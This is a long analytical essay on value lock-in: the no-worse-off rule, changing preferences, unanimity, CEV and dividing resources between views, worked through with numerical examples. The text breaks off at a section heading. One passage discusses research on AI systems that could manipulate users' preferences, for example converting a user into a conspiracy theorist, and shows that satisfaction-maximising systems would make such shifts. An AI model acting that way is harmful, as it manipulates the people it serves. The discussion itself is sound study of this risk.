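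The commenter who compared overrating with underrating gave a statistical argument for the penalty, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose a society can keep a familiar way of life worth 8 or choose one of 20 strange futures. Each strange future has a 1% chance of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth 5. The society rates each one 10 too high a tenth of the time, 10 too low a tenth of the time, and correctly the rest of the time. About nine times in ten, at least one strange future is rated 15 or more. A society that picks the highest-rated option will therefore usually give up a life worth 8, and more than nine times in ten the future it gets instead is worth 5. Ratings that are too low do much less damage.

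A penalty of 8 would prevent nearly all these mistakes, but the society would also miss almost every future that was really worth 15. The same commenter noted that the need for a penalty "dissolves" if the society keeps track of how uncertain its ratings are. In this example, a future rated 15 has only about a 7% chance of being worth that much, so its expected value is about 5.7. The society should therefore keep its familiar life even without a penalty. If its ratings were too high only one time in a thousand, and too low equally rarely, the expected value would be about 14 and the society should move.

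The statistical argument therefore supports caution while people are bad at judging strange futures, and the caution should fade as they improve. It gives no reason to penalise a future that people understand well just because its values are different. To justify that penalty, Armstrong has to rely on his claim that a change of values is itself a loss.

### Judging for someone who will change

Economists and philosophers have looked for ways to judge changes without relying on people's preferences at a single moment. To illustrate three of them, suppose Cem lives in a village and could move to a town or a city. He hates cities but would come to love living in one.

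| Cem's tastes | Village | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in the village | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Formed in the town | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Formed in the city | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, whose work on the subject began with *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971), judges each step by the tastes a person has when taking it. By this standard, Cem's life improves when he moves to the town (6 instead of 5) and again when he moves to the city (7 instead of 6). But he would refuse to move directly from the village to the city, because with his village tastes he rates the city only 3.

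A person whose tastes kept turning against their surroundings could move in circles, with every step an improvement by their tastes at the time. Von Weizsäcker rules this out when tastes are adaptive, which means roughly that someone who would choose to move still prefers the new place once they are used to it. Cem's tastes are adaptive, so he has no reason to go back. However, a skilled manipulator could also use a series of small, welcome steps to lead someone to a place they would have refused at the outset. That person might not regret the move either, so a lack of regret doesn't show that someone wasn't manipulated.

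The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes choosing the option with the highest weighted sum of the selves' utilities. If Cem moves directly to the city, his village self loses 2 units and his city self gains 4. If only these two selves count, the move is right by this rule when the village self has less than two-thirds of the weight.

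This is the welfare-maximising rule applied within one life, and it has the same difficulty with units. If the city self's numbers were twice as large, the village self would need more than four-fifths of the weight to prevent the move. Also, if Cem stays in the village, his city self never exists, and it isn't obvious that someone who never exists should have any weight.

### A veto for every possible self

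Carroll and colleagues avoid comparing units by applying a version of the no-worse-off rule to a person's possible selves. A policy, in their framework, determines what an AI system does in each situation. Let *θ* be a state of mind, including whatever affects how the person judges things, and let *EU*_θ(*π*) be the total value they would expect policy *π* to bring if they judged the whole period from that state of mind. Policy *π* is "unambiguously desirable" if

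> *EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(doing nothing) for every *θ* that some policy could bring about.

Among the policies that pass, they recommend one that is Pareto-efficient across these states of mind.

The words "that some policy could bring about" make this condition much stricter than requiring that a person never regret a change, because they give a veto to every self the system could have produced, including selves who never exist. Cem may move to the town, which is better than the village by all three sets of tastes, but not to the city, which is worse than the village by his village tastes.

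Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each round in which the system leaves him alone at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would value them at −100 and 100 respectively. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| Policy | By Bob's original preferences | By a conspiracy theorist's preferences | By the preferences he has in each round |
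|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show him conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

A system that maximised the last column would convert Bob. The stricter requirement forbids this, because even one round of conspiracy theories lowers the total as measured by his original preferences, so the only policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing.

Doing nothing always passes, since it can't be worse than itself, but any other policy is less likely to pass the more selves a system could produce. If each possible self independently had a 90% chance of accepting a policy, ten selves would all accept it about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time. Real selves would agree more often because they share a history, but a very powerful system could produce a great many of them. If it could persuade someone to adopt Gregg's belief that heretics must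 suffer, the fanatic that person could become would have a veto, even if the system never persuaded them.

Some changes do pass. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every possible Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

F fails on its own because Ann scores 4 by today's preferences, but it could also pass if the society could compensate her. Suppose Ben can give her one unit with nothing lost in the transfer. Everyone then has 5 by today's preferences, the same as now. If people in F would score the present at only 3, everyone also gains a great deal by the later preferences. If these are the only two possible sets of preferences, the compensated version of F is unambiguously desirable. But there is no margin by today's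 preferences, so F would still fail if even a little of the unit were lost in the transfer.

The mathematics alone can't settle whether this caution is welcome. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energetic she would want it every time. The requirement forbids both nudging Diana and converting Bob, although many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for a system that can change preferences and find that every one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

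The requirement also assumes that doing nothing is possible. An AI assistant can perhaps leave Bob alone, though the paper concedes that even this is hard to define in practice. A society has no such option with its children, because every way of raising them, including neglect, affects what they will want.

### Moral growth and drift

The best reason to let values change is that people have been badly wrong before. If the rulers of ancient Rome had been able to lock in their morals, slavery might have been permanent, and nobody today has good grounds to think all such errors have been corrected. One person's errors can be locked in too. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept serving those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have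 come to question them.

A sceptic can answer that people judge Rome by their own values, so history was bound to look like progress towards them. Suppose values took one step in a random direction every century. The values of 20 centuries ago would typically lie about 4.5 steps from today's, and those of 5 centuries ago about 2.2 steps. People would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to what they themselves believe is right, even though the steps were random. The values of 20 centuries from now would also typically lie about 4.5 steps from today's, with no reason to expect them to be better.

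The sceptic is right that getting closer to our values proves nothing, but the case against Roman slavery doesn't depend on modern values alone, since enslaved people revolted against it at the time. The Romans' mistake was partly about whose preferences to count, and a baseline that gave equal weight to the preferences of everyone in the empire would have exposed much of it. This suggests that a society could avoid some moral errors by including everyone when it sets the baseline. It would still make errors about beings whom most people leave out, which today may include farm animals and digital minds.

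Using later preferences instead would give anyone with enough power a reason to shape them. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If a person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises satisfaction as it arises will make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. This holds whether the person becomes more satisfied by learning something or by ceasing to care. Everyone in F might score 12 because they live well, or because someone has taught them to want very little.

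A compromise is to judge each outcome by the preferences people would have come to hold if nobody had intervened. This would allow for ordinary growth and stop a manipulator from setting the standard. Carroll and colleagues include it among their eight aims but object that it would not help people improve faster than they would have by themselves. Following it can also push people like Derek into lives they will hate. In a whole society, advertisers, preachers, schools and governments are always intervening, so somebody would have to decide whose influence counts as natural.

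### Change within a fixed baseline

A society can judge change by today's preferences and still allow for growth, because some of those preferences are about how preferences should change. In Armstrong's scheme, these meta-preferences can outweigh the penalty on strange futures. He says he has strong meta-preferences for accepting some changes to the human condition that would worry him at first.

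Suppose Ann likes living in a society that lets people reconsider what they want, and a change of values is worth 2 extra units to her if it comes about through open argument. F then scores (6, 6, 5) by today's preferences alone, which makes it a Pareto improvement on the present. If someone brings about the same change by deception, Ann doesn't get the extra units, so F scores (4, 6, 5) and the no-worse-off rule forbids it.

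To make this distinction, a society has to evaluate how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does this only indirectly, and they suggest letting people's preferences apply directly to changes in those preferences. Bob could then object to the way the system converted him, and Diana could approve in advance of a nudge she knew she would resent.

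*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target for any AI system with a broad role, because they change over time and vary with context. It proposes that the people affected should negotiate standards for each system's role, such as what makes a good assistant. Similarly, a society could agree on how values may change, for instance by ruling out deception, and leave open which values result. People who disagree about the right values may well find this easier to settle. But no such standard is neutral, since someone who thinks doubt is a sin will also object to changing values through open argument.

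Meta-preferences have the same weakness, because they too belong to the people of one time. A Roman who wanted his descendants to keep their ancestors' customs forever would have left no room for moral growth. Suppose Cem wants the same, and any change of values leaves him 2 units worse off, however it comes about. Even with Ann's approval, F now scores (6, 6, 3). The no-worse-off rule forbids it again, and since the total is back to 15, Ann and Ben can't compensate him without giving up their entire gain.

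## Is the no-worse-off rule an ideal or only a compromise?

The no-worse-off rule is an ideal if a society ought to follow it even when the losers are powerless and nobody has moral doubts. It is a compromise if the case for it depends on the losers' ability to resist, or on the chance that the winners are wrong. The answer matters most when one person blocks a change, as Cem did by wanting his descendants to keep their ancestors' customs. His loss is enough reason to stop the change if the rule is an ideal, but if it is a compromise, a society that could safely overrule him should do so.

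The commenter under *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* asked Armstrong whether the no-worse-off rule is an ideal or only a compromise, and Armstrong's reply left the question open. People who treat the rule as an ideal usually appeal to the separateness of persons, to consent, or to the difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

### One person's gain and another's loss

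A visit to the dentist is unpleasant, but it spares the patient worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a page of an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses this example to explain that utilitarians, when they add up welfare, treat a loss to one person and a larger gain to another as if both fell on the same patient. The philosopher John Rawls objected that this takes a principle of choice that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. Robert Nozick agreed, writing that using someone for another's benefit fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person (quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sacrifice and Separate Persons*, 2005).

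The same blog post quotes a reply by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argues that equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, as utilitarians do. By his standard, a society that rejects option M for Cem's sake gives Cem's loss of 2 units more weight than the 13 units Ann and Ben would gain. Hare is right that utilitarians don't ignore anyone, but Rawls and Nozick object that nobody compensates Cem, and giving his interests equal weight in the sum doesn't compensate him.

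However, the lack of compensation is an objection to inaction too. Suppose a clinic would give 1,000 sick people 10 units each, but its noise would take 1 unit from one neighbour, who would accept no payment. Nobody would compensate the neighbour if the society built the clinic, but nobody would compensate the sick for going without it either. Defenders of the rule can answer that the sick would be no worse off than before, and that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Many people accept that distinction, but it is an additional premise, and most of them would still allow a small harm for the sake of a very large benefit, a trade the no-worse-off rule forbids.

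Neither Rawls nor Nozick endorsed the rule. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* points out that they started from the same idea and reached very different political conclusions. Rawls wanted institutions that do as much as possible for the worst-off, so he would let the rich become worse off. Nozick protected people's rights, not their level of welfare, so he would allow a shopkeeper to lose customers to a better shop, which leaves her worse off without violating her rights.

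The economist Ravi Kanbur comes closer to accepting the rule. In *Pareto's Revenge*, Kanbur (2005) recalls his outrage as a student that economists who relied on Pareto improvements couldn't approve of taking a dollar from a billionaire to give to a pauper. If welfare is the logarithm of income, one of the formulas he discusses, the dollar is worth a million times as much to someone with $1,000 as to someone with $1 billion.

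Kanbur still favours that transfer, but he came to object to making some poor people poorer for the sake of others. In his example, two people are equally poor, and a reform would give the first 100 units and take 30 from the second. A redesigned reform would give each person 30, at an extra cost of 10. The original reduces poverty by 70 units and the redesign by 60, but he prefers the redesign because neither person loses. He adds that giving more weight to the very poorest wouldn't remove his objection, because he could construct a similar example for any set of weights. He has the same worry about global statistics, in which falling poverty in India and China can hide rising poverty in Africa.

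Kanbur accepts that few policies leave every poor person at least as well off, but says that a value judgement can't be "held hostage to practicality". His example is persuasive because the redesigned reform gives up so little. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a society that strictly followed his judgement would have to reject a reform that lifted a million people out of poverty but made one poor person slightly poorer.

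### Unanimous consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell defended unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. A passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) calls it "a blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that doesn't serve his interests. According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), Wicksell thought unanimous voting would guarantee that everyone benefits in proportion to their taxes.

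This rule would block fewer projects than one might expect, because the society can adjust each person's taxes. Suppose a park costs 9 units and is worth 10 to Ann, 2 to Ben and 1 to Cem. If each pays 3, Ben and Cem lose and vote against it, so it fails. If Ann pays 7, Ben 1.5 and Cem 0.5, all three gain and the park passes unanimously. Buchanan, who built on Wicksell's work, concluded that politics would fully resemble voluntary exchange only under unanimity. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains, any weaker voting rule lets some people impose costs on others without their consent.

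Consent carries less weight if the starting point is unjust, and Wicksell himself thought a society needed a fair distribution of property before it could tax people fairly by agreement. Unanimity also can't support transfers like Kanbur's dollar from a billionaire to a pauper. The billionaire has no reason to agree without compensation, and compensating him would mean returning the dollar.

Unanimous consent also doesn't guarantee that nobody loses. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes two parents considering buying their child an expensive toy. The toy would raise the child's welfare by 10 units, and paying for it would lower each parent's by 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves but doesn't care about the other parent, so each counts the purchase as 10 − 9 = +1. All three people favour it, but it lowers both parents'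 own welfare and reduces total welfare by 8. The parents would refuse if each cared about the other more than one-ninth as much as about themselves. Someone should therefore permit the purchase if they value the no-worse-off rule for respecting consent, but not if they value it for preventing losses of welfare.

### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

If nobody can compare welfare between people, nobody can say whether M raises the total. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the best-known version of this argument. Two economists who disagree about whether someone prefers bread to something else at a given price can ask him or watch what he buys. But no observation will settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Robbins imagines a visitor who claims that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income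 as members of a lower caste. Robbins writes that people might find this claim hateful but couldn't show that it was false.

Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that arguments like this persuaded economists to stop adding up utilities. From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" used Pareto improvements as its only test of social progress. Sen complains that this test leaves out how welfare is distributed.

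Robbins accepted that people compare one another's satisfactions every day, and he thought they could reasonably assume, on grounds of general convenience, that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction. But he considered this assumption a value judgement, not a scientific finding. In a later comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Murray Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that without a unit of satisfaction, it is meaningless to assume that two people's satisfactions are equal.

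But even if Rothbard is right, the no-worse-off rule doesn't follow. If we can't compare Cem's loss with Ann's gain, we can't say that M is better or worse than the present. Economists who rely on Pareto improvements usually make no judgement about other changes, whereas the rule forbids them. A peer reviewer quoted in *Equity and the Pareto Principle* insists that economists use the principle as a test of efficiency and not as a guide to what anyone ought to do. To justify forbidding these changes, a society needs a separate reason to favour the present whenever it can't tell which option is better.

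Robbins also held that no statement about what increases satisfaction can establish what people ought to do. The same is true of statements about who loses. In any case, a society choosing a rule for the future can't limit itself to science. Broome similarly calls welfare economics a branch of ethics in the London Review of Books.

Kanbur remembers Sen remarking in a seminar that a society can be Pareto-efficient and still be "perfectly disgusting". Defenders of the rule can reply that they needn't admire every efficient outcome, since they claim only that nobody should impose losses on others to improve it. This answers the objection to efficiency but not the objection to the rule, which would preserve even a very unequal society for ever if its total welfare couldn't grow.

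### Protecting people who can resist, or who may be right

Kanbur's other reason for returning to Pareto improvements is political. People who would lose from a reform may block it, and even if they fail, the struggle uses up resources. He expects losers to fight harder over each unit of loss than winners do over each unit of gain. He would therefore protect rich people from losses only if they could otherwise stop the reform. For him, the rule is close to an ideal when it protects the poor, but a compromise when it protects the powerful.

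The options open to Ann, Ben and Cem show how strong the political argument is. M has a total of 26, and C, in which Ann and Ben compensate Cem, has a total of 25. Suppose Cem would resist M but not C, and that successful resistance would leave everyone at 5. Then C has a higher expected total than M if his chance of success is above about 9%. If transfers are impossible, the alternative to M is P, which has a total of 18. P has a higher expected total than M only if Cem's chance is above about 73%.

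Moral doubt gives a similar result. Suppose the society isn't sure whether an uncompensated loss of 1 unit matters as much as a gain of 1 or as much as a gain of 10. On the second view, M is worth 13 − 20 = −7 compared with the present. A society that maximises expected value should prefer C to M if it gives the second view a probability above about 6%, but should prefer P to M only if that probability is above 44%. Both arguments support the rule mainly where compensation lets the society follow it with little loss of total welfare. Doubt can also count against the rule, because the present may contain a serious wrong that can't end unless someone loses.

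Compensation can also win support for a reform. Kanbur recommends designing reforms as packages, such as freer trade combined with short-term payments and long-term training for people who lose their jobs. He quotes the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a committed advocate of free trade, who told the US Congress that American trade laws usually include some help of this kind, but that poor countries can't afford it. Designing a new package for every reform takes a lot of information, so Kanbur also suggests a general system of transfers that stops anyone falling below an agreed minimum. Then a society could judge each reform by its total gains. Richer people could still lose, and Kanbur would compensate them separately if they were able to block the reform.

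### What unanimity costs

Wicksell accepted that complete unanimity would be too hard to reach. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, he relaxed the requirement to about three-quarters or seven-eighths of the votes. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this trade-off into a model in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

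They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The person expects two kinds of cost:

- The cost of being outvoted falls as the required majority rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, because the person can then veto anything harmful.
- The cost of reaching agreement rises with the required majority. It rises especially fast near unanimity, where nobody is replaceable and everyone can hold out for a larger share of the gains.

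The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. For example, let *s* be the share of people who must agree, and suppose that being outvoted costs 100(1 − *s*) and reaching agreement costs 4/(1 − *s*).

| Share who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 70% | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
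| 99% | 1 | 400 | 401 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | No limit |

The best rule requires 80% to agree, and nothing in the model makes a simple majority special. Suppose that leaving the matter to private choice would cost each person 60, for example because nobody would clear the swamps where mosquitoes breed. Collective action is then worthwhile under any rule that requires between about 48% and 92% to agree. A society that insisted on unanimity would leave the swamps uncleared, even though an 80% rule would lower everyone's expected costs from 60 to 40.

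Buchanan and Tullock would use stricter rules for decisions that could do someone serious damage, such as taking away established rights. They mention city zoning rules, which may require near-consensus among neighbouring owners before a plot can change its use. If being outvoted cost 100 times as much in the numerical example, the best rule would require 98% to agree and the total cost would be 400. Someone who could do without collective action at a cost of 60 should then refuse to take part. But even a 98% rule, in a world of 8 billion people, would let the majority overrule 160 million.

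In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock reverse the commenter's suggestion. They treat unanimity as the ideal and majority rule as one of several "practical expedients". *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes the cost of reaching decisions as the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity. This ideal is weaker than the one Rawls's and Nozick's objection suggests. On this account, people want a veto much as they want insurance, and they will give it up if it costs more than it is worth.

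### A hundred policies

People may also give up their vetoes because they expect to win more often than they lose. Suppose a society considers 100 policies, each of which gives 10 units to a random 60% of people and takes 5 from the other 40%, with a new draw each time. The no-worse-off rule forbids them all unless the winners compensate the losers. The welfare-maximising rule approves them all, since the average gain from each is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

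If someone gains from *W* of the policies, their overall result is

> 10*W* − 5(100 − *W*) = 15*W* − 500.

They lose overall only if *W* is 33 or less, and the chance of that is about one in 22 million. On average *W* is 60, so the average person gains 400. Everyone would have good reason to accept the welfare-maximising rule if they knew these odds before the first draw. This argument is a more precise form of Hicks's defence of uncompensated losses, which is that they should even out over many changes.

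The winners could compensate the losers each time by paying about 3.3 units each. But in a world of 8 billion people, someone would have to identify and pay 3.2 billion losers 100 times. If this used up more than 4 units per person each time, it would more than cancel the gains from the policies.

Even after all 100 policies, about 360 of the 8 billion people would be worse off than when they started, so a strict no-worse-off rule would forbid the whole series as well as each policy in it. However, the society could wait until the end and compensate only those 360 people, which would take about 4,200 units in total, roughly a billionth of the total gain. The series would then be a Pareto improvement on the starting point. Someone who objects to uncompensated losses can therefore accept the series with this compensation, as long as they judge people's whole lives and not each decision.

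### When losses don't even out

The argument works only if there are many decisions and their losses fall on different people. Suppose the society instead makes one irreversible decision that is 100 times as large, giving 1,000 units to a random 60% of people and taking 500 from everyone else. The average gain is still 400, so the welfare-maximising rule treats this choice the same as the 100 smaller ones. But each person's chance of ending up worse off rises from one in 22 million to 40%.

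A person who doesn't mind risk would still accept the gamble. Someone who counted each unit of loss as more than three units of gain would refuse it, because at a weight of three the expected loss (0.4 × 500 × 3) equals the expected gain (0.6 × 1,000). To refuse the series of 100, that person would have to count losses several hundred million times as heavily as gains.

Repetition doesn't help either if the same people keep losing. The next table shows how someone fares over the 100 policies if their chance of gaining from each is below average.

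| Chance of gaining from each policy | Average result | Chance of losing overall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +400 | 1 in 22 million |
| 50% | +250 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 40% | +100 | 9% |
| 30% | −50 | 78% |
| 0% | −500 | 100% |

A moderate disadvantage is tolerable, since someone with a 40% chance of gaining each time would still expect to gain overall. Someone whose chance is below one in three should expect to lose. If the same 40% of people lost every time, compensating them would take a third of the winners' gains, compared with a billionth of the total gain when losses were random.

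Buchanan and Tullock accept a limit of this kind. They say their analysis has little relevance for a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if one group clearly dominates when the society chooses its rules, because that group would have no selfish reason to give the others an equal say. They think the analysis still works in a diverse society if people can move between groups, so that no coalition is permanent.

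Value lock-in could make either problem worse. If it settles one enormous question, such as who controls most of the world's resources, there is no series of decisions over which gains and losses could even out. If it only fixes the rules for many later decisions, losses could still even out. But if those decisions divide people by values that can't change, a religious minority that loses the first vote will probably lose the hundredth too, because it can't convert anyone in between. A society in that position has reason to give such groups a guaranteed minimum or a veto over some decisions, even if it uses the welfare-maximising rule for everything else.

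### Agreeing before and after

Before the first draw, each of the 100 policies is a Pareto improvement in expectation, because everyone expects to gain 4 units. After the draw, 40% of people have lost 5. Buchanan and Tullock argue that the Pareto test differs between the two situations because people choose differently in each. Someone who doesn't know their future position chooses rather like a representative of the whole group, while someone who knows it has a particular interest to defend. People could therefore agree unanimously, in advance, to a rule that allows later decisions without unanimity.

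Consent in advance can also support redistribution, which people who know their positions would never approve unanimously. Suppose one person will have 9 units of resources and another will have 1. If neither knows who will be rich and both are cautious, both would prefer to agree on 5 each. Once they know, the rich one would refuse. In another chapter, *The Range and Extent of Collective Action*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that the unanimity test fails here. Even if bargaining took no time or effort, requiring everyone's consent afterwards would prevent a kind of insurance that everyone wanted beforehand.

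Such agreements justify less if nobody actually made them. Someone who loses a fair bet has little to complain about if they accepted it, but more if they would have accepted it and nobody asked them. Most people are born under rules they never approved, and everyone born after a lock-in would be in that position. People also know a good deal about themselves before they are old enough to agree to anything. If Cem already knows that his land is poor, it won't comfort him that someone who didn't know this would have taken the risk.

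People may also agree in advance because they are wrong about the odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* questions the usual assumption that, when outcomes are uncertain, a trade is obviously good if everyone expects to benefit from it. Suppose a policy gives 10 units to each person in half the population and takes 12 from each person in the other half. The average person loses 1 unit. But if everyone puts their own chance of gaining at 70%, everyone expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4 units, and the policy passes unanimously even though they can't all be right. A sensible safeguard is to check whether everyone would still expect to gain if they all shared some single set of odds. The 100 policies pass this test if everyone's chance is 60%, but this policy can't, because the average chance of gaining is only 50%.

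### What each answer assumes

| Answer | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The rule is an ideal for every decision | Other people's gains can't outweigh an uncompensated loss, failing to help is not a loss, and the baseline is fair |
| Unanimity is the ideal, and weaker voting rules are compromises | Consent is what makes collective decisions legitimate, and reaching agreement is costly |
| The rule is a compromise | Welfare is comparable between people and a higher total is better, but losers can resist or the winners may be morally mistaken |
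| The welfare-maximising rule is acceptable by consent in advance | There are many decisions, losses fall on different people, nobody knows their position beforehand, people judge the odds correctly, and advance agreement is binding |

These answers can support the same policy but differ on when it should change. Suppose Ann and Ben compensate Cem because he might otherwise resist, and they later acquire the means to prevent any resistance. If the rule is only a compromise and they have no moral doubts, they no longer have a reason to compensate him, whereas if it is an ideal, they owe him as much as before. A weak party to a permanent settlement therefore has good reason to ask why the others are offering protection, and to want guarantees that will still hold when it can no longer resist.

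## How do proposals for keeping today's mix of values handle the conflict?

A promise to keep today's mix of values could mean giving each group's preferences a weight that matches the group's present strength, or letting each group keep its present share of resources. The difference matters to a small group because the first approach can leave it with nothing.

Suppose group A holds 90 of 100 units of resources and group B holds 10. Each group gets 1 point from every unit that goes to its own favourite use and nothing from units that go to the other's. If *a* units go to A's use, and the society weights the two scores by 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is

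> 0.9*a* + 0.1(100 − *a*) = 10 + 0.8*a*.

The sum rises with every unit A receives, so a society that maximises it gives A all 100. B gets nothing, despite having a tenth of the weight. The same happens if the groups start at 51 and 49. With three opposed groups at 40, 35 and 25, the first gets everything, although the other two together have 60% of the weight.

If each group keeps its units, the division stays at 90 and 10. Bargaining from there changes nothing, because any gain for A is a loss for B.

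Weights that copy today's distribution of values preserve it only if each group's score rises with its units in a particular way. With weights of 90 and 10, the groups would get 90 and 10 units if each group's score were the logarithm of its units, but about 99 and 1 if it were the square root.

### Acting on what people would want after reflection

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from today's people but doesn't try to preserve what they value now. He wants an AI to work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals on the EA Forum, quotes this definition and explains that the AI would act only where people's improved wishes strongly agree, with no strong disagreement. It would need much less agreement to veto something that people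 would predictably regret. If it found too little agreement, it should fail visibly instead of forcing a result.

Suppose half of B's supporters hold their view because of a factual mistake and would join A if they knew better. CEV would then treat the split as 95 to 5. If a firm 5% counts as strong disagreement, the AI leaves the question alone and the present owners go on using their resources. If it doesn't, A may get everything. CEV therefore doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum, and someone could end up worse off by their present values because the AI concluded that they would have abandoned those values.

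Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step, after which humanity would move to whatever arrangement it wanted next. So only the starting procedure is fixed, but it already settles a great deal. The survey points out that counting only living humans would lead to a very different future from also counting animals and digital minds.

The survey also expresses doubt that anyone could verify the result. If an AI reported that everyone would come to agree with its designers after enough thought, people who had not done the thinking would struggle to show that it was wrong. To address this problem, Yudkowsky proposes safeguards, including a "Last Judge" who can veto the outcome and a way to halt the process before it does anything irrevocable. These would probably catch a grotesque error, but a subtler one would be harder to catch because the judge has only today's moral views to go on and might mistake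 a real discovery for a malfunction, or the reverse.

In a decentralised version, each person has an AI that works out their considered preferences, and the AIs bargain over any differences. No single process then has authority over everyone. According to the survey, however, this version has no way to catch mistakes that everyone shares, and an AI that represents someone's preferences may also gradually shape them.

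### Giving each view its own share

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Lloyd works out in detail how to divide resources between views. His theory is about one person torn between moral theories, but a society could use it as a model.

Lloyd imagines a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Suppose that, under each theory, the charity it favours does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If the donor maximises total value, weighted by her confidence in each theory, she gives every dollar to global health. Lloyd thinks she should split the money 60/40 instead. He treats each theory as an imaginary owner of a share of her resources equal to her confidence in that theory. The owners can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other.

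Trade helps most when each owner's spending harms the other. In another of Lloyd's examples, two equally credible theories have 100 units to spend on three goods.

| | Each unit of X | Each unit of Y | Each unit of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| Second theory | −10 | 9 | 10 |

If each owner spends 50 units on its favourite, the effects cancel and both score 0. If they agree to buy only Y, both score 900.

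Owners can also trade influence over a decision now for influence over a later one. Lloyd describes two theories, one that gives most weight to the present decision and one that gives most weight to the later one. If each theory controls half the budget for each decision, each scores 750. If each instead controls the whole budget for the decision to which it gives more weight, each scores 1,100.

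A society that applied this to groups would first have to measure their shares. The donor's confidence is an obvious measure for her theories, but groups could be measured in at least two ways, by headcount or by wealth. If A has nine-tenths of the people and half the wealth, dividing resources by headcount immediately takes some from B, while dividing them by wealth preserves today's inequality. Once the shares are set, no group loses by trading, because each can refuse. But a group can still be made worse off by what others do with their own shares, as happens under both theories when the owners buy X and Z.

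The comparison with one person is weakest when minds change. Lloyd thinks a person should not be ruled by the "dead hand" of her past beliefs. If she loses confidence in a theory, its share shrinks, and so do its rights under earlier deals. Lloyd also revises deals when new facts emerge. In one example, there is a 20% chance of a later windfall. The first owner gives up its preferred use of 50 units now in exchange for control of about 25 extra units if the windfall arrives. When it arrives, Lloyd recalculates the deal as though both owners had expected it, and the first owner gets only about 5 extra units.

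Recalculating a deal inside one person's head cheats nobody, but two real groups would see it as an insurer refusing to pay. The first group would never have signed if it had foreseen the recalculation. A society of groups therefore needs deals that still hold when new information arrives.

A proposal to keep today's mix of values must also decide what happens to a view's share of resources when people convert. If resources follow the converts, view B could fall from 10 units to 1 through persuasion alone. If resources stay with the view, they may serve values that nobody holds any more.

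Lloyd's shares also don't depend on how much is at stake. If everything came to matter 100 times more under the second theory, the person who holds it would get nothing extra. Lloyd replies that theories have no common scale for comparing such claims. His example uses total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest average. Suppose a change raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If a unit of total happiness matters as much under total utilitarianism as a unit of average happiness does under average utilitarianism, the change matters 12 billion times as much under total utilitarianism. Other exchange rates give equally odd results in other cases.

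This reply is fair for abstract theories but less convincing for people, who routinely compare how much something matters to each of them. If 10 units would relieve B's members of great pain but give A's members only mild pleasure, many people would want the division to reflect that difference.

When a decision can't be divided, Lloyd would give each owner a chance of deciding equal to its share. If A and B held a single lottery for all 100 units, B would have a 10% chance of getting them all and a 90% chance of getting none. If they drew separately for each unit, B would usually get between 7 and 13. So the lottery preserves the mix only when there are many separate draws.

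### Splitting the gains from a deal

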